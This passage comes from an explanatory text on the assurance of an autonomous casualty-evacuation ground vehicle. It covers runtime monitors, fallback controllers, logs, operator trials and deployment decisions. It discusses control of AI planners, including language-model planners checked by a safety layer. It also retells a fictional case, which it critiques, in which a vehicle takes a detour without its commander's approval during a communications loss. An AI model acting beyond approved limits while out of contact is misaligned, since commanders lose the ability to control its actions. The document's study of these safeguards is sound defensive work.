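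Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the last two steps always yield a plan that satisfies the formulas, whatever the language model proposes. If the proof holds for the software as they built it, any remaining failures must come from the formulas, because the second language model misinterpreted a rule or left something out. The patients' safety therefore depends on whether those formulas are correct and complete for the street. For a mission with a known route, a person can read the few formulas before departure, a precaution that seems to take little effort.

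For the evacuation, the designer should add a rule that the UGV must reach the post. The designer would still need a probabilistic model checker for the 2% limit, because formulas of this kind cannot express that limit.

RoboGuard also depends on its map, which comes partly from software that has learned to recognise objects. Such software is much harder to prove correct, because nobody can write down in logic what a crowd looks like to a camera. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) concluded that fully verifying a complete, complex system is probably unrealistic and that formal methods can supply only part of the evidence. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) lists learned components and unpredictable surroundings among the reasons formal methods have had limited influence on autonomous systems. Tools for verifying neural networks exist, but the usual workaround is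 the one in the evacuation model, which reduces the detector to two numbers, 90% and 20%, and relies on tests to support them.

RoboGuard's map contains no such numbers. If the robot's software wrongly labels the group at the junction as a row of parked scooters, nothing in the map would prompt the second language model to write a rule about people there, and the automaton accepts a plan to drive through. No check before departure will find that error if the plan and the rules come from the same map.

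## Monitoring the plan during the mission

A proof made before departure relies on the map of the streets at that time. Ten minutes later, a lorry may be blocking a street, the people at a junction may have moved, or a building may have cut the radio link. An instruction such as "Drive along River Road" also leaves open how fast to pass a doorway and how much room to give a pram. The steering software decides these details several times a second, and nobody has verified its choices in advance.

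A runtime monitor can detect a closed street or a failed link by checking whether the plan's assumptions and limits still hold. Steering needs a different check, which must cover each short stretch of driving before the vehicle enters it.

### From assumptions to tests

The engineers who verified the plan know what they assumed, so they are the right people to write the monitor's list. Each assumption needs a test that the vehicle or its operator can carry out on the way, and a response that someone has chosen beforehand. For the evacuation, the list might begin like this (the thresholds are invented):

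| Assumption | Test during the trip | Response if the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| River Road is clear | The drone flies ahead and films nobody in the roadway | Slow down, examine the obstruction, recalculate the risk |
| The group on Market Street has not changed | The drone's look is less than a minute old when the UGV turns in | Look again before entering |
| The UGV keeps to its times | It passes each junction within 30 seconds of the schedule | Continue if it can still arrive by minute 15, otherwise replan and ask the commander |
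| The operator can reach the UGV | A test message arrives at least once a second | Follow the branch for a lost link |
| Both patients can bear the trip | Pulse and breathing stay within the medic's limits | Ask the medic |
| Nobody is in the way | The clear space ahead is longer than the stopping distance | Stop |

Some assumptions have no such test. A single trip cannot show, for example, whether the drone really detects 90% of obstructive groups.

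### A second group on River Road

Suppose the drone detected a warning sign on Market Street, so the UGV set off along River Road at minute 2 and should arrive at minute 13. At minute 6 the drone films a second group standing in River Road, three minutes' drive ahead of the UGV. If this group also has a 5% chance of blocking the road, and a blockage would make the patients late, the trip no longer meets the 2% limit.

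The UGV does not need to stop yet, because the drone can examine the group while the UGV drives towards it. If the drone has found no sign by minute 8, the risk falls to 0.65% and the UGV continues. If it has found one, the risk rises to 19% and no option meets the limit. Turning back would take six minutes and Market Street at least another six, so the patients would arrive at minute 20 or later. Continuing is therefore better even at 19%, and a monitor that turned the UGV round whenever the risk passed 2% would make the patients certain to be late.

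The 5% estimate is doubtful here because someone may have carried the barrier into Market Street to send the UGV towards the people on River Road. If the commander therefore raises her estimate to 20%, the risk is still 3% after a look that finds no sign.

She can settle all this before departure. She might instruct the UGV that, if both roads show a sign, it should continue, slow to walking pace near the second group and stop for anyone in its path. Covering 100 metres at 1.5 metres per second instead of 5 adds about 47 seconds, and the UGV has two minutes to spare.

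### Rules that a program can check as it goes

*A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems* (Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz, 2009) describes a monitor for unmanned helicopters at Linköping University in Sweden. In the paper's scenario, helicopters search for injured people after a tsunami and deliver boxes of food and medicine. The monitor checks rules written in temporal logic with time limits. Some rules require a condition to last, such as a box staying attached until the helicopter puts it down, and others require progress, such as gaining enough height soon after take-off.

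A person chooses which conditions matter enough to monitor, taking into account how hard they are to measure. Comparing every measurement with the planner's prediction would be simpler, but a monitor that raised an alarm at any difference might abort a flight because the altitude was 4.984 metres instead of 5.

The monitor samples the situation at regular intervals, for instance ten times a second, and after each sample it rewrites every rule as whatever remains to be satisfied. Take a rule that the radio link must never be down for more than a second:

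1. While the link works, the rule stays as it is.
2. When a sample finds the link down, the program adds a demand that it return within one second.
3. Each further sample without a link shortens the remaining time by a tenth of a second.
4. If the link returns in time, the program drops the demand. If it does not, nothing that happens later can satisfy the rule, and the monitor raises the alarm at once.

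The program can derive many rules from the planning model. If picking up a box makes "attached" true and putting it down requires "attached" several minutes later, the program monitors the condition in between. Otherwise it would detect a lost box only when the helicopter reached its destination. The monitor must also track the helicopter's current action. Doherty and colleagues show this with a rule based on altitude alone, which checks the box only once the helicopter has climbed above seven metres and so misses a box that falls off during the climb. For the UGV, a similar rule could require the patient compartment to stay latched from loading to unloading.

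Sensor errors cause false alarms, and Doherty and colleagues warn that a persistent one could stall the whole system. Suppose one sample in 1,000 wrongly shows the compartment open. At ten samples a second, an 11-minute trip would produce between six and seven false alarms. Requiring three "open" readings in a row would almost eliminate them if the errors were independent, but would delay a real alarm by a fifth of a second. It would not help if there were mud on the sensor, because every sample would be wrong.

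After an alarm, the helicopter cancels its plan, brakes if necessary and hovers. The software can then correct the planner's assumptions before replanning. For example, if the helicopter could not take off with its load, the new plan should give it fewer boxes. After repeated failures, the software can abandon some goals or ask a person.

The group found that the monitor needs little computing power. Even in the worst case, the helicopter's 1.4 GHz computer could check about 2,500 rules like the one for the radio link every tenth of a second, and the missions used a few dozen at most. Those tests do not measure how many real faults the monitor would catch. Recovery was easier in simulation because the simulator could report where a dropped box had landed. The group had not yet tested the monitor with a helicopter that had to find the box itself.

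### Proving the next few seconds

An alarm after a rule is broken comes too late if the rule is "do not hit anyone". Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, presents a method that checks a car's movements before the car makes them. Its aim is legal safety, which *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, an article by Pek and three colleagues, defines as never causing an accident whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The car repeats these steps as it drives:

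1. The ordinary planner proposes a path for the next few seconds.
2. A separate program calculates every place that each car, cyclist or pedestrian could lawfully reach in that time, allowing for measurement errors.
3. It finds how far the car can follow the proposed path and still have a way out.
4. From that point it computes a fallback manoeuvre that avoids all those places and ends in a state where the car can safely remain, such as standing in a safe area or following another car at a safe distance.
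5. If it finishes in time, the car may drive the checked part of the path. If it finds no fallback or runs out of time, the car carries out the fallback from the previous round.

The proof works by induction. The car starts parked, which is safe. In every later round, it either has a new fallback or still has the old one, which remains valid because the earlier calculation covered everything other road users could lawfully do. The car stores the fallback in a separate memory so that it can still be used if the planning computer fails.

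Pek first tested part of the method on a learning program that changed lanes on a simulated motorway. The program crashed in nine of ten runs without the check and in none with it. He then carried out 127 test drives in a BMW, sometimes with a planner that proposed random paths. The other moving cars and pedestrians were simulated.

For busier scenes, he used recordings of real traffic in Munich. Even with a planner that ignored other road users, the car completed a left turn across oncoming traffic after waiting at the junction for less than two seconds. But it braked at up to 6 metres per second squared, which would be painful for a passenger with a broken leg. Recorded road users cannot react to the car, so these tests give only limited evidence about crowds.

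The guarantee holds only if other road users act lawfully. *Self-driving cars drive more safely with new algorithm*, a summary of the article issued with a release from its publisher, includes the condition that other road users drive legally. In one of the Munich scenarios, a man looking at his phone walks into the road. Pek's rules forbid pedestrians to cross in front of a passing vehicle, so the normal prediction would have excluded his crossing. Pek removed that rule before the test, and the fallback slowed the car in time. The test shows that the method can handle an unlawful act that someone has anticipated.

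During the evacuation, people may break the traffic rules, whether deliberately as part of an obstructive group or without thinking because they are frightened. The UGV should therefore assume that people can go anywhere they can physically reach. The table applies this assumption to people who move at up to 2 metres per second and a UGV that needs half a second to react.

| UGV's speed | Braking | Time to stop | Distance to stop | How far a person can move meanwhile |
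|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | Gentle, 2 m/s² | 3 seconds | 8.8 metres | 6 metres |
| 5 m/s | Firm, 4 m/s² | 1.75 seconds | 5.6 metres | 3.5 metres |
| 1.5 m/s | Gentle, 2 m/s² | 1.25 seconds | 1.3 metres | 2.5 metres |

If the UGV drives at 5 metres per second and brakes gently, anyone within six metres of its path might step in front of it before it stops. In a narrow street that includes everyone on both pavements, so the UGV could rarely drive that fast. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the same trade-off for cars, where comfortable braking requires predicting further ahead and makes the car more cautious. It uses a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared as a compromise. When the UGV carries wounded passengers, it is better to brake gently and drive slowly near people.

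Legal safety also concerns who causes an accident, so a UGV that stops correctly meets the standard even if it is then surrounded and brings the patients no closer to the medical post. The method cannot replace the drone on River Road either, because it covers only the next three to six seconds, according to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020).

### A simple controller in reserve

Runtime assurance is a broader design that uses one controller for performance and another for safety. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify normally drives the vehicle. When it is about to leave the safe range, a switch transfers control to a simple controller that engineers have verified. Computer scientists have known this design as the Simplex architecture since the 1990s.

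The switch must act while the simple controller can still succeed. In the gentle-braking case above, a UGV moving at 5 metres per second must start responding at least 8.8 metres before an obstacle. If the switch acts at 8 metres, the vehicle will hit the obstacle even if the braking controller works perfectly. Switching back needs a stricter condition, such as 12 metres of clear road for two seconds. Otherwise the vehicle could alternate between the controllers and jolt the patients each time.

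An army can update the complex controller without repeating the proof, provided that the vehicle's physical limits stay the same. Pek makes a similar argument for certifying only the safety layer. The complex controller can even be a language model, as in *SanDRA* (2025), which computes fail-safe manoeuvres alongside the model's driving decisions. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every driving behaviour supplies both a planned path and a fail-safe one, with further layers to fall back on. For a UGV, these layers might be slowing down, pulling into a side street and finally stopping.

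The weak point is usually something that the switch and both controllers share. If all three rely on the software that mistook the group at the junction for parked scooters, none of them receives any information that people are there. A separate radar that stops the vehicle for any solid object, however the software classifies it, would reduce this risk.

### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these methods treat a stationary vehicle as safe, but stopping can leave patients under fire or keep them from surgery. In Ukraine, an evacuation robot carrying two elderly civilians stopped after a drone attack, and they had to spend the night in its trailer.

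The instructions should distinguish between stopping for a person and stopping to wait. A stop to avoid hitting someone usually lasts seconds, and the UGV should make it however urgent the situation aboard is. A stop to await instructions can last much longer and should happen only in places the commander has approved, such as a courtyard or an underpass. Before the UGV enters an exposed stretch, the monitor checks that it can reach the next of these places or return to the last one, so that it can drive to shelter if shooting starts.

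Pek's method can express part of this. In the left-turn test, the fallback was not allowed to end inside the junction, and a planner could rule out stops on an exposed stretch of road in the same way. But if someone steps out on that stretch, the UGV must stop for that person, even though stopping there endangers its passengers. No fallback can meet both requirements, so the commander has to consider that risk before choosing the road.

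### When the link fails

A UGV with patients aboard may be wrong to turn back when it loses its link, as drones often do. If the link fails at minute 6 on River Road, the UGV is seven minutes from the medical post and four minutes from its starting point, which has no surgeon.

An opponent can also break the radio link by jamming it. If the UGV always stops when it loses the link, he can choose where it stops. If it is allowed to do more when the link fails, he can remove the commander's supervision whenever he likes. It is safest if the commander decides before departure exactly what the vehicle may do without contact, and losing contact gives it no further permissions.

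Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that a commander should set the purpose and limits of a mission and let the machine work out the details, partly because constant supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can attack. In their fictional evacuation, a soldier needs urgent surgery, but the airspace is too dangerous for a helicopter. A UGV offers three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly hidden under trees. He tells it to put concealment before speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the travel time.

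On the way, the UGV raises more dust than expected. It slows down, which adds 2–3%, and reports this. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The UGV tries to message the commander but fails because it is in a communications dead zone, and it takes the detour without waiting. The commander receives the news partway through the detour and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as a machine showing the initiative one would expect of a good subordinate. The story also exposes several difficulties with delegation:

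- **The order is ambiguous.** "Notify me with a recommendation" could mean that the UGV must wait for an answer or only that it must report. The order does not cover what happens if no answer comes.
- **The approval comes too late to be a decision.** If the detour had led into an ambush, the commander could not have prevented it. The log should show that the UGV acted on its own and that he agreed later.
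- **Small delays add up.** It is unclear whether the 7% includes the earlier slowdown. If each delay counts separately, three delays of 4% would add 12% without triggering a report.
- **A percentage is a poor measure of harm.** On River Road, a 7% delay is about 46 seconds, and the patients would still arrive before minute 15. A limit on the arrival time would spare the commander a needless question.

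A clearer evacuation order would be: "If you cannot reach me for 30 seconds, take any road on the approved list that gets you there by minute 15. If there is none, go to the nearest approved shelter and keep calling." An engineer can verify this order before departure, and an investigator can check afterwards whether the UGV obeyed it. It is much harder to verify how a machine will interpret a commander's general intent, and a fictional vehicle provides no evidence that a real one would interpret it correctly.

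### What the log must contain

To judge a decision by what people knew at the time, an investigator needs to know when each piece of information arrived as well as when the event happened. Part of the log for River Road might read:

| Minute | Entry |
|---|---|
| 6:00 | Drone films people standing in River Road |
| 6:05 | Film reaches the UGV, the monitor marks "River Road is clear" as false, and the UGV slows |
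| 8:00 | Drone reports a warning sign. Estimated risk of lateness: 19% if the UGV continues, 100% if it turns back |
| 8:10 | Commander sees both figures and orders the UGV to continue |
| 8:40 | Resident phones to say that the people are waiting for a bus |

The phone call does not affect whether the order at 8:10 was justified. Without the times, an investigator might think the commander knew about the bus when giving the order.

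The same care applies to the vehicle's own data. The Linköping monitor can wait a fraction of a second for late sensor readings before it checks its rules, and some may arrive later still. The log has to keep the version that the monitor used, even if a more accurate one becomes available afterwards. It should also contain:

- the planning model, its limits and the software versions
- each estimate, with its source
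- the options that the planner rejected, and the fallback that was ready at each moment
- every alarm, including those that the operator dismissed
- every loss of contact, and what the vehicle did during it
- each approval, with the name of the person and what was on the screen

An opponent may destroy or capture the vehicle, so the vehicle should encrypt its log and send copies whenever the link allows. In the story by Hepworth and colleagues, the UGV also reviews its own mission afterwards. Such a review may help engineers, but investigators need the original records, because a fault that caused errors during the mission could also cause errors in the review.

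The service should keep the logs of uneventful trips too, because its estimates of how often groups obstruct depend on them.

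## Trials and the decision to deploy

Before the first patient gets into the UGV, someone has to decide whether it may carry people. That decision needs evidence from trials of both the vehicle and the people who will read its explanations and act on them.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

An explanation can raise an operator's trust in the planner, change how quickly he decides, and help him accept good plans or reject bad ones. A trial has to measure these effects separately, because one can improve while another gets worse. Suppose an operator judges 100 plans without explanations and 100 similar plans with them, and 20 plans in each set have a serious flaw. The results below are invented.

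| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 78 |
| Flawed plans rejected, out of 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 83 |

The operator makes more correct decisions with explanations, and he would probably say he trusts the planner more. But he approves 15 flawed plans instead of 10. If the flaw is that the UGV passes a school at full speed, the explanations have made the service more dangerous.

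In 2018 Chakraborti and colleagues tested model reconciliation on 27 people in a mock search and rescue. Each participant played a commander with an out-of-date map, while a robot at the disaster site planned its routes on the correct one. On each of 12 maps, the participant judged whether the robot's route was the best available or merely workable. Participants gained 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could give up five points to see an explanation, which consisted of corrections to their map.

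Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. The researchers had warned them that accepting an impossible route would lose them 400 points, but every route was possible. The experiment therefore shows that people can follow explanations of workable plans, but not whether they would reject an unworkable plan or keep their extra trust in the robot after seeing one.

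The robot could avoid explanations by taking the routes the commander expected. Those routes had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best routes. Explaining the robot's best routes took two or three corrections. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when a route was the best one on their own map.

In a companion experiment, 22 people took the robot's role and explained 12 plans to a teammate by marking up a map. Participants who only had to convince the teammate mostly listed every difference between the two maps, while those who also had to use as little information as possible mostly found the smallest sufficient explanation. Operators may therefore need training to keep their radio messages short.

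Singh, Miller and Reid (2021), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, gave people only plans with a known weakness. Their 24 participants, some from defence science and government, supervised simulated UAVs that had to photograph vessels, visit friendly sites and sometimes deliver pallets. In each of six tasks, the participant saw the planner's proposal and then an intelligence update that the planning model could not represent, such as fog over part of the map. The participant then wrote a better plan, along with plain English instructions that would let the planner produce one. The researchers translated the instructions into temporal logic by hand and ran the planner again.

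The new plans scored about 10% higher than the originals on average, but were still about 8% below the best possible score. Of the 144 sets of instructions, nine failed to improve the plan, and one of these made it worse because the participant had misunderstood the update.

General rules sometimes worked better than detailed orders. In the fog task, many participants' own plans sent a UAV to a particular square to take its photograph. They told the planner only that the UAV should not photograph in the fog, and the planner found a shorter route that they had missed. In a task with a hostile vessel, however, the participants' own plans scored higher than the planner's versions of their instructions. Participants could have corrected this if the experiment had shown them the results.

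These findings support letting a medic or a resident add a rule such as "walking pace past the school" shortly before departure. They do not show that people would notice the missing school themselves, because every participant received the crucial fact in writing. Speed is also a problem, since people had no time limit, the researchers took about half an hour to do the translation for all six tasks, and the planner averaged more than five minutes on one task.

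A test is better when it mixes good and bad advice. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) describes a study in which 30 people managed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered another as a fallback. The recommended plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because the software lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. Each participant used three versions of the display. One showed basic information about the plans, another added the software's reasoning, and the third also included its predictions and their uncertainty.

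When the display gave participants more information, they chose better plans and trusted the software more, and their response times and workload did not increase. This is the best support here for explaining plans to operators, although choosing between two plans on a screen is easier than noticing that both are wrong.

Miller also led experiments for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. According to the University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions*, people using an AI planner allocated resources better and trusted the planner more when they received explanations than when they didn't. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the improvement, so the result gives little support for a decision to deploy a vehicle.

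### When an explanation is too convincing

Overreliance means accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong. Explanations can encourage it because people may take the presence of a reason as a sign that the machine is competent. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was correct. Their tasks included judging the tone of reviews and answering law school admission questions.

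*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports a more hopeful result from a task closer to route planning. Across five experiments, 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Their overreliance depended on how much effort it took to check the AI's answer. Explanations reduced it when they made a hard maze easy to check, but complicated explanations gave people little reason to check.

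For the evacuation, this favours explanations that an operator can check at a glance. An operator who reads "River Road is clear" may simply agree. If he reads "Nobody has checked River Road since 07:15", he knows to have it checked, and a photograph from the drone lets him see the road for himself.

A service can also make people think before they see the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of doing this with 199 people, including asking them for a decision first. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A service that chooses its display by operators' preference could therefore easily choose one that does less to prevent overreliance.

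The UGV operator could name the road he expects before the planner's choice appears. This takes a few seconds, and he has time for it during the two-minute drone check. His training should also include flawed plans, presented without warning, such as one with a school missing from the map or a travel time that is plainly too short. The instructor then records how many flawed plans the operator rejects, how many good ones he rejects, and how long he takes.

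### How many trips without a late arrival?

The commander permits a 2% risk of lateness. If that is the true risk on every trip, and the trips are independent, the chance that *n* trips in a row all arrive on time is

0.98ⁿ

A vehicle with a 2% risk of arriving late on each trip has a 5.03% chance of completing 148 trips without a late arrival, and a 4.93% chance of completing 149. Claiming a risk below 2% with 95% confidence means that a vehicle with a risk of 2% or more would have less than a 5% chance of achieving the same record. The claim therefore requires at least 149 trips without a late arrival.

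A good vehicle could also easily fail this test. The look-first plan has a calculated risk of 0.5%, and at that rate the UGV would more likely than not be late at least once in 149 trips. A longer test that allows one or two late arrivals would give the UGV a better chance of passing at the same 95% confidence.

| Late arrivals permitted | Trips needed | Chance of passing if the true risk is 0.5% |
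|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 47% |
| 1 | 236 | 67% |
| 2 | 313 | 79% |

The service has to choose a row before the first trip. If it starts with 149 trips and extends the test after each late arrival, it gives a bad vehicle several chances to pass.

The same calculation applies to operators. To claim with 95% confidence that an operator misses fewer than one flawed plan in ten, the instructor needs to see him reject 29 flawed plans without missing one.

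It is hard to make 149 trips independent. Suppose the service makes about ten trips a day for 15 days, and lateness depends mostly on the day, because of rain or a street market. The trips are then closer to 15 independent observations than to 149. Fifteen faultless observations support only the claim that the risk is below about 18%.

The behaviour of the people at the junction matters even more. If role players gather on Market Street but always step aside, every trip arrives on time, and even a UGV that ignored the drone's reports and drove straight down the street would pass the test. The 149 trips would then be good evidence about the motors, brakes and travel times, but not about obstruction.

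The service could have role players obstruct 5% of the trips at random, but that would give it only seven or eight obstructive groups. Testing the detector separately is more efficient. If role players obstruct on 75 trips and the drone misses them on eight, its true miss rate is unlikely to exceed 20%. With a 5% chance of obstruction, a 20% miss rate means a 1% risk of lateness, which is within the limit.

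The 5% still has to come from counting groups on real streets, and it applies only to the streets where they were counted. In another district, groups might obstruct 20% of the time and give less obvious signs, so that the drone detects only 80% of the groups that obstruct. The risk of lateness there would be 4%. The 149 trips in the first district would not have revealed this, even if the vehicle and its software were identical.

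The US Army met the same limit with terrain in November 2026, when soldiers in Honolulu tested UGVs from six companies for supply and casualty evacuation. MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements* reports that some machines lacked mobility or carried their weight too high to be stable. An officer pointed out that a system that struggles in Hawaii's jungle could still be useful in Europe. By the same reasoning, a system that does well in the jungle could fail in a street full of parked cars.

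The companies have about 45 days to improve their machines before another assessment. The Army designs the missions for that assessment with the unit that would use the machines. This sequence is sensible as long as nobody applies the earlier results to the altered machines. A new detector or a heavier battery can change the risk, so at least the affected tests have to be repeated.

### Simulation, failure search and field exercises

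A computer can simulate 100,000 evacuations overnight, but if the programmer enters the same estimates as before, the result will again be a 0.5% risk of lateness, which does not confirm the estimates. Simulation is more useful for details that are awkward to calculate by hand, such as the drone's report arriving just as the UGV is turning.

Random simulation spends most of its time on trips where nothing goes wrong. Another program can look for trouble deliberately. In 2015 Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing, which they used on a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. For the UGV it would work as follows:

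1. The simulator gives the search program control over everything that the planner does not decide, such as the movements of the group, errors in the sensors and the moment when the radio link fails.
2. The program tries a sequence of these events and receives a score. The score is high if the trip ends in a collision or a late arrival, and higher still if the events are individually likely.
3. It uses the scores to decide which sequences to try next.
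4. After many attempts, it reports the most likely failures that it has found.

It might reveal that the link sometimes drops just before the drone reports a warning sign, and that the UGV treats the missing report as "no sign". Engineers could fix this fault in an afternoon. In a random simulation, they might have missed it among thousands of on-time trips, and a field exercise might never have produced it.

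The number of failures that such a search finds does not measure how often they will happen, because the program was looking for them. A search that finds none may have stopped too soon. The search can also vary only what the simulator contains, so its tests would not include a man climbing onto the vehicle for a lift unless somebody had programmed that behaviour.

Field exercises supply some of what the simulator lacks, including mud, glare, tired operators and people who misunderstand instructions. But they are slow and expensive, and no responsible service will put a real casualty at risk in a test. A service should therefore use the search to find likely failures, repeat the worst of them in the field with role players and a manikin aboard, and use the results to correct the simulator.

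### The DARPA Triage Challenge

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run a field competition for rescue robots for three years. Teams send drones and ground robots into a simulated disaster to find casualties, assess injuries from a distance and help medics decide whom to treat first. Under DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), every team faces the same scenario and learns only its general nature beforehand, such as an earthquake that has brought down a building. Actors and manikins serve as the casualties. Using the same scenario makes the teams comparable, and withholding its details stops them from tuning their robots to one course.

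The events became harder each year, and the conditions in 2025 included smoke and darkness, according to DARPA's *Systems Competition* page. The final took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training ground in College Station, Texas. *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…* (Herschbach, 2026) lists scenarios at a military compound, in a residential area after a tornado and at a critical infrastructure site after an attack. The University of Maryland's team, RoboScout, won the main prize using drones and robot dogs.

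According to UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства*, which summarises an Ars Technica report, RoboScout and the medics working with it found every casualty the organisers had placed, while medics who searched without robots found about half. The team also identified three casualties who had seemed stable but were getting worse from internal bleeding.

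This is much better evidence than a demonstration without a comparison. In the summer of 2026, RoboScout had rehearsed at a staged pile-up of 13 vehicles in Virginia, where two drones and three robot dogs had ten minutes to search before the medics went in. One medic told Tucker (2026) that the assessments and live pictures were "game-changing". His opinion matters, but no other medics worked the same scene without the robots, so the rehearsal could not show how much difference the robots made.

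It is still unclear what caused the improvement in Texas. RoboScout's staff steered the machines by hand for almost 40% of each run, UA.News reports, even though the robots can operate autonomously. Some of the advantage may have come from having more cameras at the scene, and remotely driven robots might have done as well. The head of the programme said the teams had trained their models mostly on simulations, so they still had to check them on data from real trauma patients. A contest on one training ground is not enough to prove that teams of people and machines do better than the alternatives, though Herschbach quotes DARPA's director as telling the participants, "We've decisively proven" it.

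According to DARPA, half of the final score depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located casualties and sorted them by urgency. Another 20% depended on the share of severely injured people whom medics treated in time, and the remaining 30% on setting the right priorities for evacuation. These measures closely reflect what matters to patients, but none of them records whether a medic noticed when a robot's assessment was wrong.

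That omission matters because the display could easily cause overreliance. In the rehearsal, the medics' tablets marked each casualty with a pin coloured red for urgent, yellow for less urgent or black for dead. A medic who trusts a wrong black pin will run past someone she could save. The photographs beside the pins give her a quick way to check them. In the maze experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking quick. The organisers of a future event could place a few wrong pins on purpose and count how many the medics catch.

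For the evacuation UGV, the challenge provides evidence for using robots to find patients and decide who travels first. It provides little evidence about the journey to the medical post, because the published accounts don't mention anyone playing a resident who blocks the way.

### An assurance case for the evacuation

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use and setting. It combines test results, proofs and assumptions so that a reader can see which evidence each conclusion depends on. Topcu and colleagues warn that such an argument is useful only in its intended context and should state what it does not guarantee.

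Two published guides describe how to build a safety case. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists the topics it must cover, but sets no pass mark. It also requires an independent assessment and indicators that show whether the safety argument still holds once the product is in use. The University of York's SACE guidance (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments, 2022) divides the work into stages. Developers begin by defining the operating context and the hazardous scenarios within it. Later they have to show what happens if the system is outside that context, which for the UGV could mean snow, nightfall or a wrong turn into the next district.

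A short case for the running example could read as follows.

**Claim.** Under the look-first plan, the UGV brings two stable patients to the medical post with at most a 2% risk of arriving late, and stops for anyone in its path.

The setting is Market Street and River Road, in daylight and dry weather. The vehicle runs the tested software, a trained operator is connected to it by a working radio link, and no organised group is trying to stop it.

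**Evidence.**

| What the case has to show | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The plan keeps to the 2% limit | A probabilistic model check | Depends on the estimates entered |
| About 5% of groups obstruct | Counts on these two streets | Obstruction is rare, so the estimate is rough |
| The drone recognises most obstructive groups | Trials with role players | Actors may be easier to recognise |
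| Travel times are right | Timed trips on both roads, on many different days | Too few days with heavy traffic |
| The UGV stops in time | Braking tests with moving dummies, checks of the fallback manoeuvre | Both fail if the sensors miss a person |
| The operator rejects flawed plans | Unannounced flawed plans in training | He may be more alert in training |
| The monitor notices broken assumptions | Faults that engineers introduce on purpose | Covers only the faults they thought of |

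The plan is based on the assumptions that River Road is clear, that the patients can tolerate a 13-minute trip and, about once in 200 trips, a 27-minute one, and that the people on the street have not learned how the planner uses the drone.

The strongest counterargument concerns River Road, the escape route, for which the case contains less evidence than for Market Street. Once the vehicle is in regular service, people will have weeks to learn that a barrier on Market Street sends it to River Road. Deployment will therefore change the street conditions observed in the trials, so more trials beforehand cannot answer this objection.

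The service can reduce part of this risk. The drone can fly ahead along River Road after every alarm, and the commander can vary the departure times. She can also exclude districts where someone has recently tried to stop a vehicle on purpose. There is no reliable estimate of the remaining risk, which is a reason to approve the UGV for a short period and watch what changes.

Someone other than the person who wants the vehicle approved should write down the strongest counterargument. Developers tend to look for evidence that their system works, much as the watchers in Kabul looked for evidence of an attack. An independent reviewer who has to argue against approval is more likely to ask about River Road.

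### Approval, restriction or refusal

The decision also depends on the alternative. If a crewed ambulance can reach the patients in ten minutes, a commander has little reason to accept an untested UGV. If the alternative is a six-hour wait under fire, she may reasonably accept a risk higher than 2%, but she should change the limit openly and record why, rather than interpret the evidence more generously so that the vehicle meets the old limit.

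The UGV should be approved for the stated setting if the evidence in the table comes from these streets and this software version, the reviewer's objections have been answered, and a named person accepts the remaining risk. The approval should have an end date.

**Restricted deployment** is appropriate if the evidence has gaps that the service can cover in other ways. The UGV might carry only supplies until it has made enough trips, as the Ukrainian regiment near Kharkiv is doing. It might carry patients only when the drone has checked both roads, or only with a medic walking beside it and an operator ready to brake.

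Deployment should be refused if nobody has tested the detector on local people, if an opponent has already adapted to the drone, or if the UGV cannot reliably stop for a pedestrian. In the last case, restricting the deployment would not be enough, because bystanders have not agreed to take part in a trial.

Some events should suspend or end an approval without waiting for its end date:

- **An injury or a near miss.** The service suspends the UGV until an investigator has read the log.
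- **Late arrivals.** If the calculated risk of 0.5% is right, two or more late arrivals in 50 trips have a chance of less than 3%. Two should therefore prompt a review of the model. Four in 50 would be unlikely even at a risk of 2%, and should end the approval.
- **Too many alarms.** The drone should see a warning sign on about 12 trips in 50. Twenty or more would have a chance of less than 1%, so either the people on Market Street or the detector must have changed.
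- **Signs of adaptation.** Barriers appear when the drone flies and disappear when it leaves, or somebody is waiting on River Road after an alarm.
- **A change to the system.** An update to the planner, the detector or the brakes suspends the approval until engineers have repeated the tests that it affects.
- **A change to the setting.** The service wants to use the UGV at night, in another district or for patients who cannot bear a delay.

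The operator should be able to suspend the UGV immediately, without asking permission. Only the person who approved its deployment, or their successor, should be able to return it to service. People will still need evacuation while the UGV is suspended, so the approval also has to name the crew and vehicle that will take over.
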